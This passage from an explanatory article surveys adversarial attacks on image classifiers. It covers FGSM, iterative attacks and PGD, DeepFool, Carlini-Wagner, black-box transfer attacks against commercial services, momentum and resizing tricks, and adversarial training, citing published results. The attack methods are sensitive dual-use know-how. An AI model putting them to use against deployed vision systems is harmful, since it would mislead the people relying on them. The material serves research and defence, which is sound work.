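A longer step doesn't necessarily help, even when the model is linear. The earlier example could have a fourth class, D, with weights (2, −2) and a probability too low to affect the signs. A step towards B would then raise B's logit by 2ε but D's by 4ε, so a large enough ε would change the label to D. Goodfellow and his co-authors had warned of this accident, and it has many more chances to happen with 998 other wrong classes instead of two or three. In a deep network, the gradient also changes along the step.

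Liu and colleagues found the same failure on five other ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. Most one-step targeted images did not get the target label even from the network used to make them, regardless of the size of the change. When a targeted attack does succeed on one network, other networks seldom give the image the target label. Untargeted steps along the plain gradient, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 grey levels, made the network used to compute them misclassify 95–99% of the images.

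Their explanation is that, apart from the effects of clipping, all the images a one-step attack can produce from one photograph lie on a single straight line, which may pass through the regions of only a few classes. To test this, they mapped the labels each network assigned on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis of the plane was the input gradient of VGG-16, one of the five networks, and the other was a random direction. The plane contained between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 labels, depending on the network.

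This evidence comes from only one photograph, and the gradient led away from the true class, not towards a target. Still, the 2% that Carlini and Wagner measured is about the share of labels that Liu and colleagues found on a plane aimed at no particular target, even though a line aimed at a target should reach it more often than an arbitrary line would. The two results come from different networks, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to reaching a distant class.

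## Repeating the step: iterative attacks and projected gradient descent

On ImageNet, a larger budget does little to strengthen FGSM. In their large-scale paper, Kurakin and colleagues report that Inception v3's error rate under FGSM stays between 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Their paper on the physical world tests budgets up to ε = 128. Accuracy stays roughly level until ε = 32 and then falls slowly to almost zero, but by then the noise has made the pictures unrecognisable even to people.

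### Why a longer step stops helping

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and uses it to take a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget. If the loss curves along the way, the later part of the step may achieve nothing or undo what the earlier part achieved. For example, accuracy under the one-step least-likely attack rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. With 50,000 test images, this means that more than a thousand images misclassified at ε = 8 were classified correctly at ε = 16.

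An invented example with two pixels shows how an attack can get stuck. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels in grey levels, and let s be the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one, so that the label changes when s falls below zero. Suppose that

s = 3.5 − u − v + 2·max(0, v − 1.5)

Brightening either pixel lowers s at first, but once v passes 1.5, any further brightening of the second pixel raises it. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, where both pixels affect the score equally, so it brightens both by ε. The score falls to 0.5 at ε = 1.5 and then stays there, because the second pixel's effect now cancels the first's. FGSM therefore fails at every budget, although u = 4 and v = 1 would give a score of −1.5. To find that point, the attacker has to stop partway and recompute the gradient.

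### The basic iterative method

The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in the physical-world paper, replaces the long step with many short ones:

x₀ = x

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result. The clipping keeps each value between 0 and 255 and within ε of its value in the original image, however many steps the attack takes.

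Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel value that moves in the same direction every time needs ε steps to reach the edge of its range, and the extra steps allow for some changes of direction. With ε = 8, a value can take one step the wrong way and nine the right way and still finish at the edge. Because the steps are whole numbers, the altered image can be saved in an ordinary 8-bit file without rounding.

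In the two-pixel example with ε = 4, the rule gives five steps:

| Step | Changes (u, v) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 4, 1 | −1.5 |

After two steps the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign, so the attack reverses direction on that pixel and the label changes at the third step. At the fifth step, clipping holds the first pixel at 4. The lowest possible score is −2, at v = 1.5, but steps of a whole grey level repeatedly skip that value.

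Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, mention another way to stay within the budget by setting α to ε divided by the number of steps. The attack then never needs to clip to the budget, but a pixel value that changes direction even once can no longer reach the edge of the budget.

How much the repetition gains on ImageNet is less clear than one might expect. At ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues measured a top-1 error of 65% for FGSM and 78% for BIM on an undefended Inception v3. Dong and colleagues, attacking a network of the same design, report success rates of 72.3% for FGSM and 100% for its iterative version. On three other ImageNet networks their one-step attack succeeded for 55–73% of images and the iterative one for at least 98.6%. (Their own contribution was to carry over part of the direction from earlier steps, mainly to help the images fool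 other networks.)

The 78% is the odd result here. BIM also levelled off in these experiments, and was better than FGSM only for ε below 48. When it failed, it usually failed completely. At ε = 16, the correct class ranked first for 25.9% of the images and in the top five for 28.8%, so it ranked second to fifth for only 2.9%. A vanished gradient on some images would explain this, and that can happen when a network is so confident that the loss rounds to zero. However, the standard training of Inception v3 includes label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, so this explanation is only a guess.

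### Aiming every step at the least-likely class

The iterative least-likely method uses the same α, clipping and number of steps, but moves towards the class that the model considered least probable on the clean image:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y_LL)))

The attacker chooses y_LL once, at the start, and keeps it throughout. These are the accuracies that Kurakin and colleagues measured for the undefended network under the two iterative attacks:

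| ε (0–255 scale) | BIM, top-1 | BIM, top-5 | Least-likely, top-1 | Least-likely, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 43.1% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 34.8% | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 28.8% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

At ε = 16, the least-likely method causes an error on more than 99% of images, far more than its one-step version. At ε = 2, where it takes only two or three steps, it pushes the correct class out of the top five less often than BIM does.

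This target may work better partly because of the softmax gradient. When an attack moves away from the correct class, the error terms it uses shrink towards zero as the model becomes more confident. When it moves towards a class with almost no probability, that class's error term is close to −1, so the attack has a clear direction from the first step.

The 99% figure includes any wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose the target class. In their tests, the iterative sign attack succeeded on 98% of ImageNet images even for the targets they list as least likely. The average L∞ change was 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, or about 8 grey levels. Repeated steps can reach targets that a single step misses because the attack can change direction whenever the gradient changes.

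Iterative perturbations are also finer than FGSM's, which became a disadvantage once Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed the images.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as an ordinary problem in constrained optimisation: find the permitted image with the highest loss. The standard method for large problems of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD):

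xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces an image outside the permitted set with the nearest one inside it. Under an L∞ budget, projection clips each value separately. Under an L2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. For example, if δ is (3, 4), with length 5, and the budget is 2.5, the projected perturbation is (1.5, 2). The attack is called "descent" because it minimises the negative of the loss.

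With an L∞ budget and the same step size and number of steps, PGD differs from BIM only in its starting point. BIM starts from the clean image, while PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, but usage varies, and Mądry and colleagues describe repeated FGSM as "essentially" PGD.

PGD's random start lets an attacker run it many times on the same image from different points, and only one run needs to succeed. Repeating BIM is pointless because it always gives the same result for the same image. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD, one run of 40 steps left 93.2% of test digits correctly classified at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, and twenty such runs left 90.4%. A random start can also help a single-step attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 on the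 0–255 scale, plain FGSM lowered accuracy to 27.5%, while a small random change followed by FGSM lowered it to 19.6%.

More steps made a much larger difference. Using steps of 2 grey levels, PGD reduced the accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 network from 92.7% on clean images to 1.2% after 7 steps and 0.8% after 20. A network ten times as wide had an accuracy of 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD.

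Mądry and colleagues also plotted the loss along the line from each of five CIFAR-10 images to its FGSM and PGD versions. The FGSM direction sometimes raised the loss faster near the clean image, but PGD always reached a higher loss by the edge of the budget. This fits the linear explanation, under which the sign step is guaranteed to be best only over short distances. Some PGD perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the clean image, so FGSM could not have found them with a step of any length.

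### Do different starting points find the same weakness?

An attack that increases the loss step by step could easily get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss even though a much higher value exists elsewhere within the perturbation budget. If this happened often, the result of PGD would depend mostly on the starting point.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from a new random point each time. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a small number of steps. They then used 100,000 starting points for five images from each dataset. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

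The runs ended at different images, about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So each image seems to have many separate maxima with almost the same loss, and PGD needs to find only one of them.

They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD, which would make PGD a "universal" test among such attacks. They also used PGD to generate the examples for adversarial training for this reason.

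The evidence for similar losses is strong for the images they examined, but it supports the conjecture less firmly. As they acknowledge, no number of runs would find an isolated maximum that gradients don't lead to. All the runs also use the same loss function and arithmetic. If rounding has reduced the gradient to zero throughout the budget, a hundred thousand starts will all fail, and their agreement will look like evidence of robustness. AutoAttack, a later test suite, therefore combines two variants of PGD with two other attacks. The 20 runs on MNIST also show that small differences between maxima can still determine whether the label changes.

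### Why the sign is still there

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because that solves the linear problem in one step. With many steps, the attacker could use the gradient itself, as in ordinary gradient descent, and clip the result to stay within the budget.

Mądry and colleagues kept the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. A sign step with α = 2 moves every pixel value by 2 grey levels, whatever the size of the gradient. The length of a raw-gradient step depends on that size, which can differ greatly between networks and, as Dong and colleagues noticed, between steps of the same attack. When Yang and colleagues tuned both versions, they tried step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for the sign but had to search from 1 to more than 10,000 for the raw gradient.

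They tested both versions on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using seven steps and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. With the sign version, 86.9% of the pixel values ended at the edge of the budget and accuracy fell to 43.2%. With the raw version, 59.1% reached the edge, many others hardly changed, and accuracy fell to 44.5%. Small gradients give small steps, so the raw version leaves part of the budget unused. It also loses information through clipping, because a value that overshoots the edge by a lot ends in the same place as one that overshoots by a little.

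Yang and colleagues remove the second problem by storing an unclipped copy of the perturbation. Each step computes the gradient at the clipped image and adds the raw gradient to the unclipped copy, which may grow beyond ε. Only the final result needs to satisfy the budget. On the same network, this method lowered accuracy to 42.9%.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, cites this as evidence that raw gradients consistently outperform PGD, and says others have also criticized the use of the sign because it discards the gradient's size. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, their method beat PGD in 17 of 19 combinations of network and budget and tied in the other two, but its largest advantage was about 1.2 percentage points. Taking the sign appears to discard some useful information, though not enough to matter in most tests.

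### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

BIM and PGD change an image by up to a limit the attacker sets. Two other iterative attacks instead search for the smallest change that alters the label, as the 2013 attack did.

DeepFool (2015) starts from the fact that this problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. With two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest way to it is straight along w:

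r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

For the four-pixel classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM, the score is 0.6 and the weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The formula gives changes of about −0.067, 0.033, −0.1 and 0.067, with an L2 norm of 0.141. The smallest successful sign step, at ε = 0.075, has an L2 norm of 0.15.

A deep network has curved boundaries, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace it at each step with its linear approximation at the current image. With several classes, the procedure is:

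1. For each wrong class k, compute the gap between its logit and that of the original label, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide the size of the gap by the L2 norm of its gradient. This estimates the distance to the boundary with class k.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new image until the label changes.

The nearest boundary is not always the one for the class with the second-highest logit. If that class trails the top logit by 1 and the gradient of this gap has norm 2, its boundary is 0.5 away. Another class that trails by 2 has a closer boundary, only 0.2 away, if the gradient of its gap has norm 10. Since the procedure can end exactly on a boundary, the attack finally enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it.

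DeepFool usually needs fewer than three repetitions, though each requires gradients for several classes. It isn't guaranteed to find the true minimum. On GoogLeNet, the L2 norm of its perturbation averaged 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. Using a single ε for all images in FGSM exaggerates this gap, as it did in the comparison on smaller networks. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image on a GPU, compared with 80 for FGSM.

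DeepFool can also minimise the L∞ norm. Each step is then the gap divided by the L1 norm of its gradient, multiplied by the sign of that gradient. For the four-pixel classifier, every pixel changes by 0.6/8 = 0.075. This is a sign step with ε calculated from the gap and its gradient.

### Carlini and Wagner: a loss on the logits

Carlini and Wagner (2016) returned to the penalty method of the L-BFGS attack and changed its parts. For a target class t, their L2 attack solves

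minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0)

where Z_i is the logit of class i. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 5, f is 2. Once the target leads, f is 0 and only the distance term remains, which pulls the image back towards the original until the label is about to change again. The search therefore settles close to the boundary. An attacker who wants a more confident mistake can replace the 0 with a negative number, so that f keeps falling until the target leads by a chosen margin.

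Here c multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so the attacker uses binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises over w, which can take any value.

Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven losses on MNIST. With random targets, it needed an average L2 change of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. Three losses based on probabilities failed on 45–56% of the images. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the target's probability, which barely responds to small changes near the clean image and then rises steeply, so no single c suits the whole search. For one of these losses, the average c was a million. The target's logit changed almost linearly between the clean image and the adversarial one, which further supports Goodfellow and his co-authors' account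 of how networks respond. Carlini and Wagner say their argument about c also applies to cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there because that loss's slope with respect to the target's logit is close to −1 when the target's probability is near zero.

The L∞ norm depends only on the largest pixel change, so its gradient is zero for all the other changes, and the optimiser keeps reducing the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change larger than a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% whenever all the changes are smaller than it.

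On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the optimisation attack always succeeded, with an average L∞ change of 0.013 on the 0–1 scale. FGSM succeeded on 51% of images and needed 0.029. The iterative sign attack also always succeeded and needed 0.014, in about a tenth of the time the optimisation attack took. When the attacker could choose the easiest target, the iterative attack needed a smaller change than the optimisation attack, 0.0078 against 0.0092. Under an L∞ budget, recomputing the gradient therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement over FGSM. The case for the optimisation attack is stronger in L2. On Inception v3, it caused an error with an average L2 change of 0.32, equivalent to changing one pixel value in forty by a single grey level. DeepFool needed about three times as large a change.

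### Cost and success compared

The table covers undefended networks. The figures for FGSM, BIM and the iterative least-likely method are top-1 error rates that Kurakin and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. Those for DeepFool and the last attack come from Carlini and Wagner, who used 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. All five are for Inception v3, while PGD's result is for the narrower CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. A minimum-change attack has no limit on the size of its change, so its distance is more informative than its success rate.

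| Attack | Gradients per image | Budget or minimum change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | Budget, ε = 16 | 65% |
| BIM | 20 | Budget, ε = 16 | 78% |
| Iterative least-likely | 20 | Budget, ε = 16 | Over 99% (any error) |
| PGD | 20 for each start | Budget, ε = 8 | 99.2% (CIFAR-10) |
| DeepFool | Several per repetition, usually under 3 repetitions | Minimum L2 change | 100%, average L2 change 0.91 |
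| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Thousands | Minimum L2 change | 100%, average L2 change 0.32 |

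## Attacking an unseen model: how gradient-sign examples transfer

FGSM and the iterative attacks need the gradients of the model under attack. An attacker without access to that model can compute the perturbation on a different one, the source model, and submit the altered image to the unseen model. This is a transfer attack, and it succeeds if the unseen model also misclassifies the image. The 2013 experiments on digits had already shown that this can happen. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest held the year before, reports that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

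### A substitute trained on labels alone

The attacker needs a source model that resembles the unseen one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who has no large set of labelled images and sees only the label that the unseen model gives each image. The attacker collects a small set of images, has the unseen model label them, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then shifts each image slightly in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, has the unseen model label the new images, and trains the substitute again. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute.

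The shifted images help because their labels carry information about where the unseen model's boundaries are. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise images instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

They used their own accounts with three companies' automated services to train digit classifiers on MNIST, then tested the attack on those classifiers and disclosed the results to the companies. The attack could change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

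| Host | Accuracy on clean digits | Substitute | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | Neural network | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 96.19% |
| Google | 92% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 88.94% |

These are high error rates for an attacker who never saw the weights, but the conditions favoured the attack. The allowed perturbation was large. In Inkawhich's tutorial, FGSM with full access to the model caused an error rate of 83.5% at the same ε. Amazon's model was also a form of logistic regression, the same type as the substitute. The results come from small models trained on digits, so they can't be used to predict how a company's own photo-recognition system would respond.

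The substitute didn't have to be accurate. The one used against the MetaMind model classified 81.2% of clean test digits correctly. Another, whose training started with 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified only 67.0% correctly, but the FGSM images made with it produced an error rate of 78.72%.

An attacker can also use a substitute to get round a defence that works by flattening the gradient. Papernot and colleagues had little success running FGSM directly on networks trained by defensive distillation, which lacked usable gradients, but images made on an ordinary substitute fooled the same networks. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression can both act as substitutes for every type of classifier tested except decision trees.

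### Stronger on one model, weaker on the next

In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale," Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between ImageNet networks at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. Two of the networks were copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images.

The attack was run on 1,000 images. Among the images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, the transfer rate is the share that the unseen model also misclassified. The plain error rate is calculated over all 1,000 images.

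| | FGSM | BIM | Iterative least-likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the source model | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Transfer rate to the second copy | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Error rate on the second copy | 52% | 51% | 32% |

The attack that most often fooled the source model transferred the least. Transfer to Inception v4, a different architecture, was lower for all three attacks, at 47%, 33% and 9%.

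However, FGSM and BIM produce almost the same plain error rate on the second copy. This rate includes images that the second copy gets wrong without any attack, about 22% of the total, so the 32% for the iterative least-likely method is only some ten points above the clean error. It also depends on how often the attack worked on the source model. If every image the source model got wrong before the attack stays wrong, FGSM newly fools it on about 43% of images and BIM on 56%. Multiplying these figures by the transfer rates gives the share of all images that fool both copies, which is 24% for FGSM and 26% for BIM. FGSM is therefore the better choice for an attacker who checks each image on the source model and submits only the successes, but the choice hardly matters for one who submits everything and will accept any error.

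The difference between FGSM and BIM matters more if the attacker wants a serious error. When Kurakin and colleagues used the top-5 measure, FGSM's transfer rate fell only to 50%, while BIM's fell to 15%. BIM evidently tended to push the correct class out of first place on the second copy, but not out of the top five.

A larger ε helps adversarial examples transfer even when it barely helps on the source model. As ε rose from 8 to 16, the number of successes on the source model increased by less than 1% for each attack, while the number that transferred increased by more than 20%.

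### Overfitting, or a smaller change?

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks may transfer less well than single-step attacks because they overfit the source model. Each step fits the image more closely to that model, including quirks that other models don't share. Dong and colleagues extend the comparison with training by likening the source models to training data and transfer to accuracy on new data. In their tests on ImageNet, the plain iterative attack's success against other networks gradually fell as they raised the number of steps from one to ten.

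But the attacks also differ in the total size of the change. With the small steps that Dong and colleagues used, any pixel value that reversed direction ended less than ε from its original value, so their experiment can't fully separate the effect of overfitting from that of a smaller L2 norm.

Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by matching the root-mean-square change at about 23 grey levels. They made untargeted images on each of five ImageNet networks, either with one step along the plain gradient or with 100 steps of an optimiser, and tested them on the other four. Those networks correctly classified 7–25% of the one-step images and 5–39% of the optimised ones. When the source was a network other than GoogLeNet, the two figures were within five percentage points in 15 of 16 comparisons. GoogLeNet's one-step images transferred clearly better than its optimised ones to the three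 ResNets. The evidence is limited, because the test used only 100 photographs and rather large changes, but it suggests that much of FGSM's advantage at a fixed ε comes from making larger changes within that limit.

Overfitting probably still contributes. If it does, attacking several source models together should help iterative attacks more than FGSM, just as more training data helps a flexible model more than a rigid one. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the resulting images on a fourth. When Inception v3 was held out, FGSM fooled it on 45.7% of images and the plain iterative attack fooled it on 72.1%. The iterative attack also did better when each of the other three networks was held out, although it had usually transferred worse than FGSM from a single source.

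### Do different models learn the same thing?

Neither account explains why a perturbation made for one model should affect another at all. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggest that neural networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights hardly depend on which training images it sees, so the directions that cause errors should be similar across the networks.

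If so, two models should often choose the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits on a maxout network and giving them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, the much less linear model from their earlier comparison. When the softmax classifier also misclassified a digit that the maxout network got wrong, it chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Over all the digits that the maxout network misclassified, the figures were 54.6% and 16.0%, largely because the other model often classified the digit correctly.

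The difference between 84.6% and 54.3% is in the direction the linear explanation predicts. The absolute figures are harder to interpret, because guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement, but models don't spread their errors evenly. At ε = 0.25, the MetaMind model in the experiment by Papernot and colleagues labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. Two models could agree on such a mistake simply because a 3 looks like part of an 8. Goodfellow and his co-authors treat the RBF network's 53.6% agreement with the softmax classifier as a sign that the RBF network also behaves partly linearly, but the resemblance between digits could also explain it. They claim only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

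FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so Papernot and colleagues compared the signs from their substitute models with those from the model under attack. The signs agreed more often than chance would predict, mainly on pixels in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Substitutes whose images transferred less well also shared fewer signs with the model under attack.

On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly orthogonal, with cosines close to 0. They conclude that similar weights cannot explain transfer between these models. They are right if "similar" means nearly identical, but the networks could still share a weaker component. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 would also look close to zero, but under the linear approximation a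 step in that direction would raise the loss about 19 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. Under the same approximation, even that much agreement is enough for an attack to transfer if the step is long.

Liu and colleagues point instead to the boundaries between classes. They mapped how five networks classified points on a plane around a photograph of an anemone fish. The region that each network labeled correctly had almost the same outline. For every network, a step along VGG-16's gradient left that region sooner than a step in a random direction. VGG-16's region also had a small hole where only VGG-16 misclassified the picture. An attack that stops in such a hole will not transfer, which would explain why very small perturbations often fool only the network used to compute them. However, the map covers only one photograph and two of its 150,528 dimensions.

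### Momentum and random resizing

Dong and colleagues wanted an iterative attack that would keep its strength without getting stuck in such holes. Their momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) adds up the gradients from successive steps and moves along the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by the L1 norm gives each gradient the same overall size, so one large gradient doesn't dominate the sum. The constant μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. At μ = 0 the method is the ordinary iterative attack, and at μ = 1, which transferred best, it adds all the gradients.

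Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 3, −1 and −1, in arbitrary units. The ordinary attack brightens the pixel once and darkens it twice. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 1, so the momentum attack brightens it three times. Momentum makes the directions steadier, and more pixels reach the edge of the budget. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting increase in L2 norm may itself help transfer.

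The momentum attack was tested on 1,000 images that every network classified correctly, so mistakes on unaltered images don't inflate the results. Adversarial images made on Inception v3 at ε = 16 fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time with FGSM, 22.8% with the ordinary iterative attack and 48.8% with the momentum version. On Inception v3 itself, the iterative attack succeeded every time, with or without momentum.

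Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed another remedy for overfitting from ordinary training, which often uses randomly altered copies of each image. Before computing each gradient, their attack enlarges the picture to a random size and adds a black border in a random position, with a probability of one half. The perturbation then has to work for many slightly different versions of the picture. These are their success rates for images made on Inception v3 at ε = 15, from 5,000 photographs:

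| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| With random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% |

Combining the two changes made the iterative attack succeed roughly four to five times as often on the unseen networks, without reducing its success on the source network. The ordinary iterative attack transferred less well in Xie and colleagues' tests than in those by Dong and colleagues, perhaps partly because Xie and colleagues used nearly twice as many steps.

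Attacking several networks at once improves transfer further. Dong and colleagues used momentum in an attack on three networks, and the resulting examples fooled a held-out network, Inception v3, on 87.9% of images. They won both the untargeted and targeted attack tracks of the 2017 contest with attacks of this kind. Xie and colleagues later reported that their combined attack had an average success rate of 73.0% against the contest's leading defences and official baselines, 6.6 percentage points above the top attack entry.

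Researchers are still refining both ideas. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive component to MI-FGSM and several of its successors, and reports a higher average success rate than plain MI-FGSM on every model tested. It also claims the best transfer so far among optimisation-based attacks, though that claim relies partly on another paper's evaluation of the method it builds on.

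Random resizing is less reliable. According to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), such transformations can reduce transfer when the source model is robust, and resizing causes most of the reduction. The paper says researchers had generally treated these transformations as helpful regardless of how the source model was trained. Overfitting alone doesn't predict the reduction. A robust source model might leave less overfitting to correct, which would explain why resizing helps less, but not why it reduces transfer.

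### Why the chosen label seldom transfers

Targeted attacks transfer much less well. Liu and colleagues used an optimiser to make images that always received the target label from the source network. The other four networks gave that label to only 0–4% of them, and larger perturbations did not help.

Their maps suggest that untargeted attacks transfer more easily because they only have to leave the region of the correct class, and the edge of that region is in much the same place for different networks. A targeted attack has to end in the region of one particular class, and the arrangement of classes differs more between networks further from the photograph. One-step targeted attacks also often miss the target even on the source network, as described earlier.

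Attacking four networks together made a fifth, held-out network assign the target label more often, to between 11% and 46% of images, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 grey levels. The higher figures, 38–46%, are for held-out ResNets, and in each case two of the four source networks were also ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no close relatives among the sources, assigned the target label to 24% and 11% of images respectively. On a plane through the anemone fish image and its altered version, the target region of a held-out ResNet was roughly centred on those of the four source networks but much smaller.

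Liu and colleagues also submitted their targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service with unknown training data and its own set of labels. They judged the service's labels irrelevant for 57% of the images made using VGG-16 and close to the target for only 2%. For images made using four networks together, the figures were 76% and 18%.

Momentum also helped targeted attacks transfer, but less than it helped untargeted ones. Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once with a perturbation limit of ε = 48, three times their usual one. Ordinary held-out networks classified 11–18% of the momentum images as the target label, compared with 3–9% for the plain iterative attack and at most 0.5% for FGSM. On held-out networks trained on adversarial examples, even the momentum attack's success rate stayed below 1%.

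## Training on one-step examples and the false robustness it can produce

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to a network's training data. FGSM produces these images with far less computation than the L-BFGS searches of 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to train a network that misclassified far fewer FGSM images. Later work showed that such a network may still fail against other attacks of the same size, because training can make the gradient that FGSM follows less useful for finding errors without removing the errors around each image.

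### Half clean, half attacked

Goodfellow and his co-authors replaced the ordinary training loss with an average of two terms:

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. Training recomputes the perturbation with the current weights at every step. However, the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so each weight update ignores how the perturbation would change in response.

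On MNIST, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. Adversarial training lowered that to an average of 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result for networks that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, though it was not significantly better than the previous best of 0.79%.

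The effect on attacked digits was much larger. At ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, the error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence on the images it misclassified was still 81.4%.

In this experiment, FGSM images made on the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained network, slightly more than images made on that network itself. This result looks more important now than it did then. An attacker who has the weights should normally do better than one who doesn't.

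### The linear case

Adversarial training has an exact formula for logistic regression. If the classes are y = 1 and y = −1 and the score is w·x + b, the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

As in the four-pixel example, the FGSM perturbation is −εy · sign(w), which changes the score by −εy‖w‖₁. Multiplying by y gives −ε‖w‖₁ for both classes, because y² = 1. The loss on the attacked image is therefore

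log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The formula in the 2014 paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y. That is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it would mean the attack lowers the loss.

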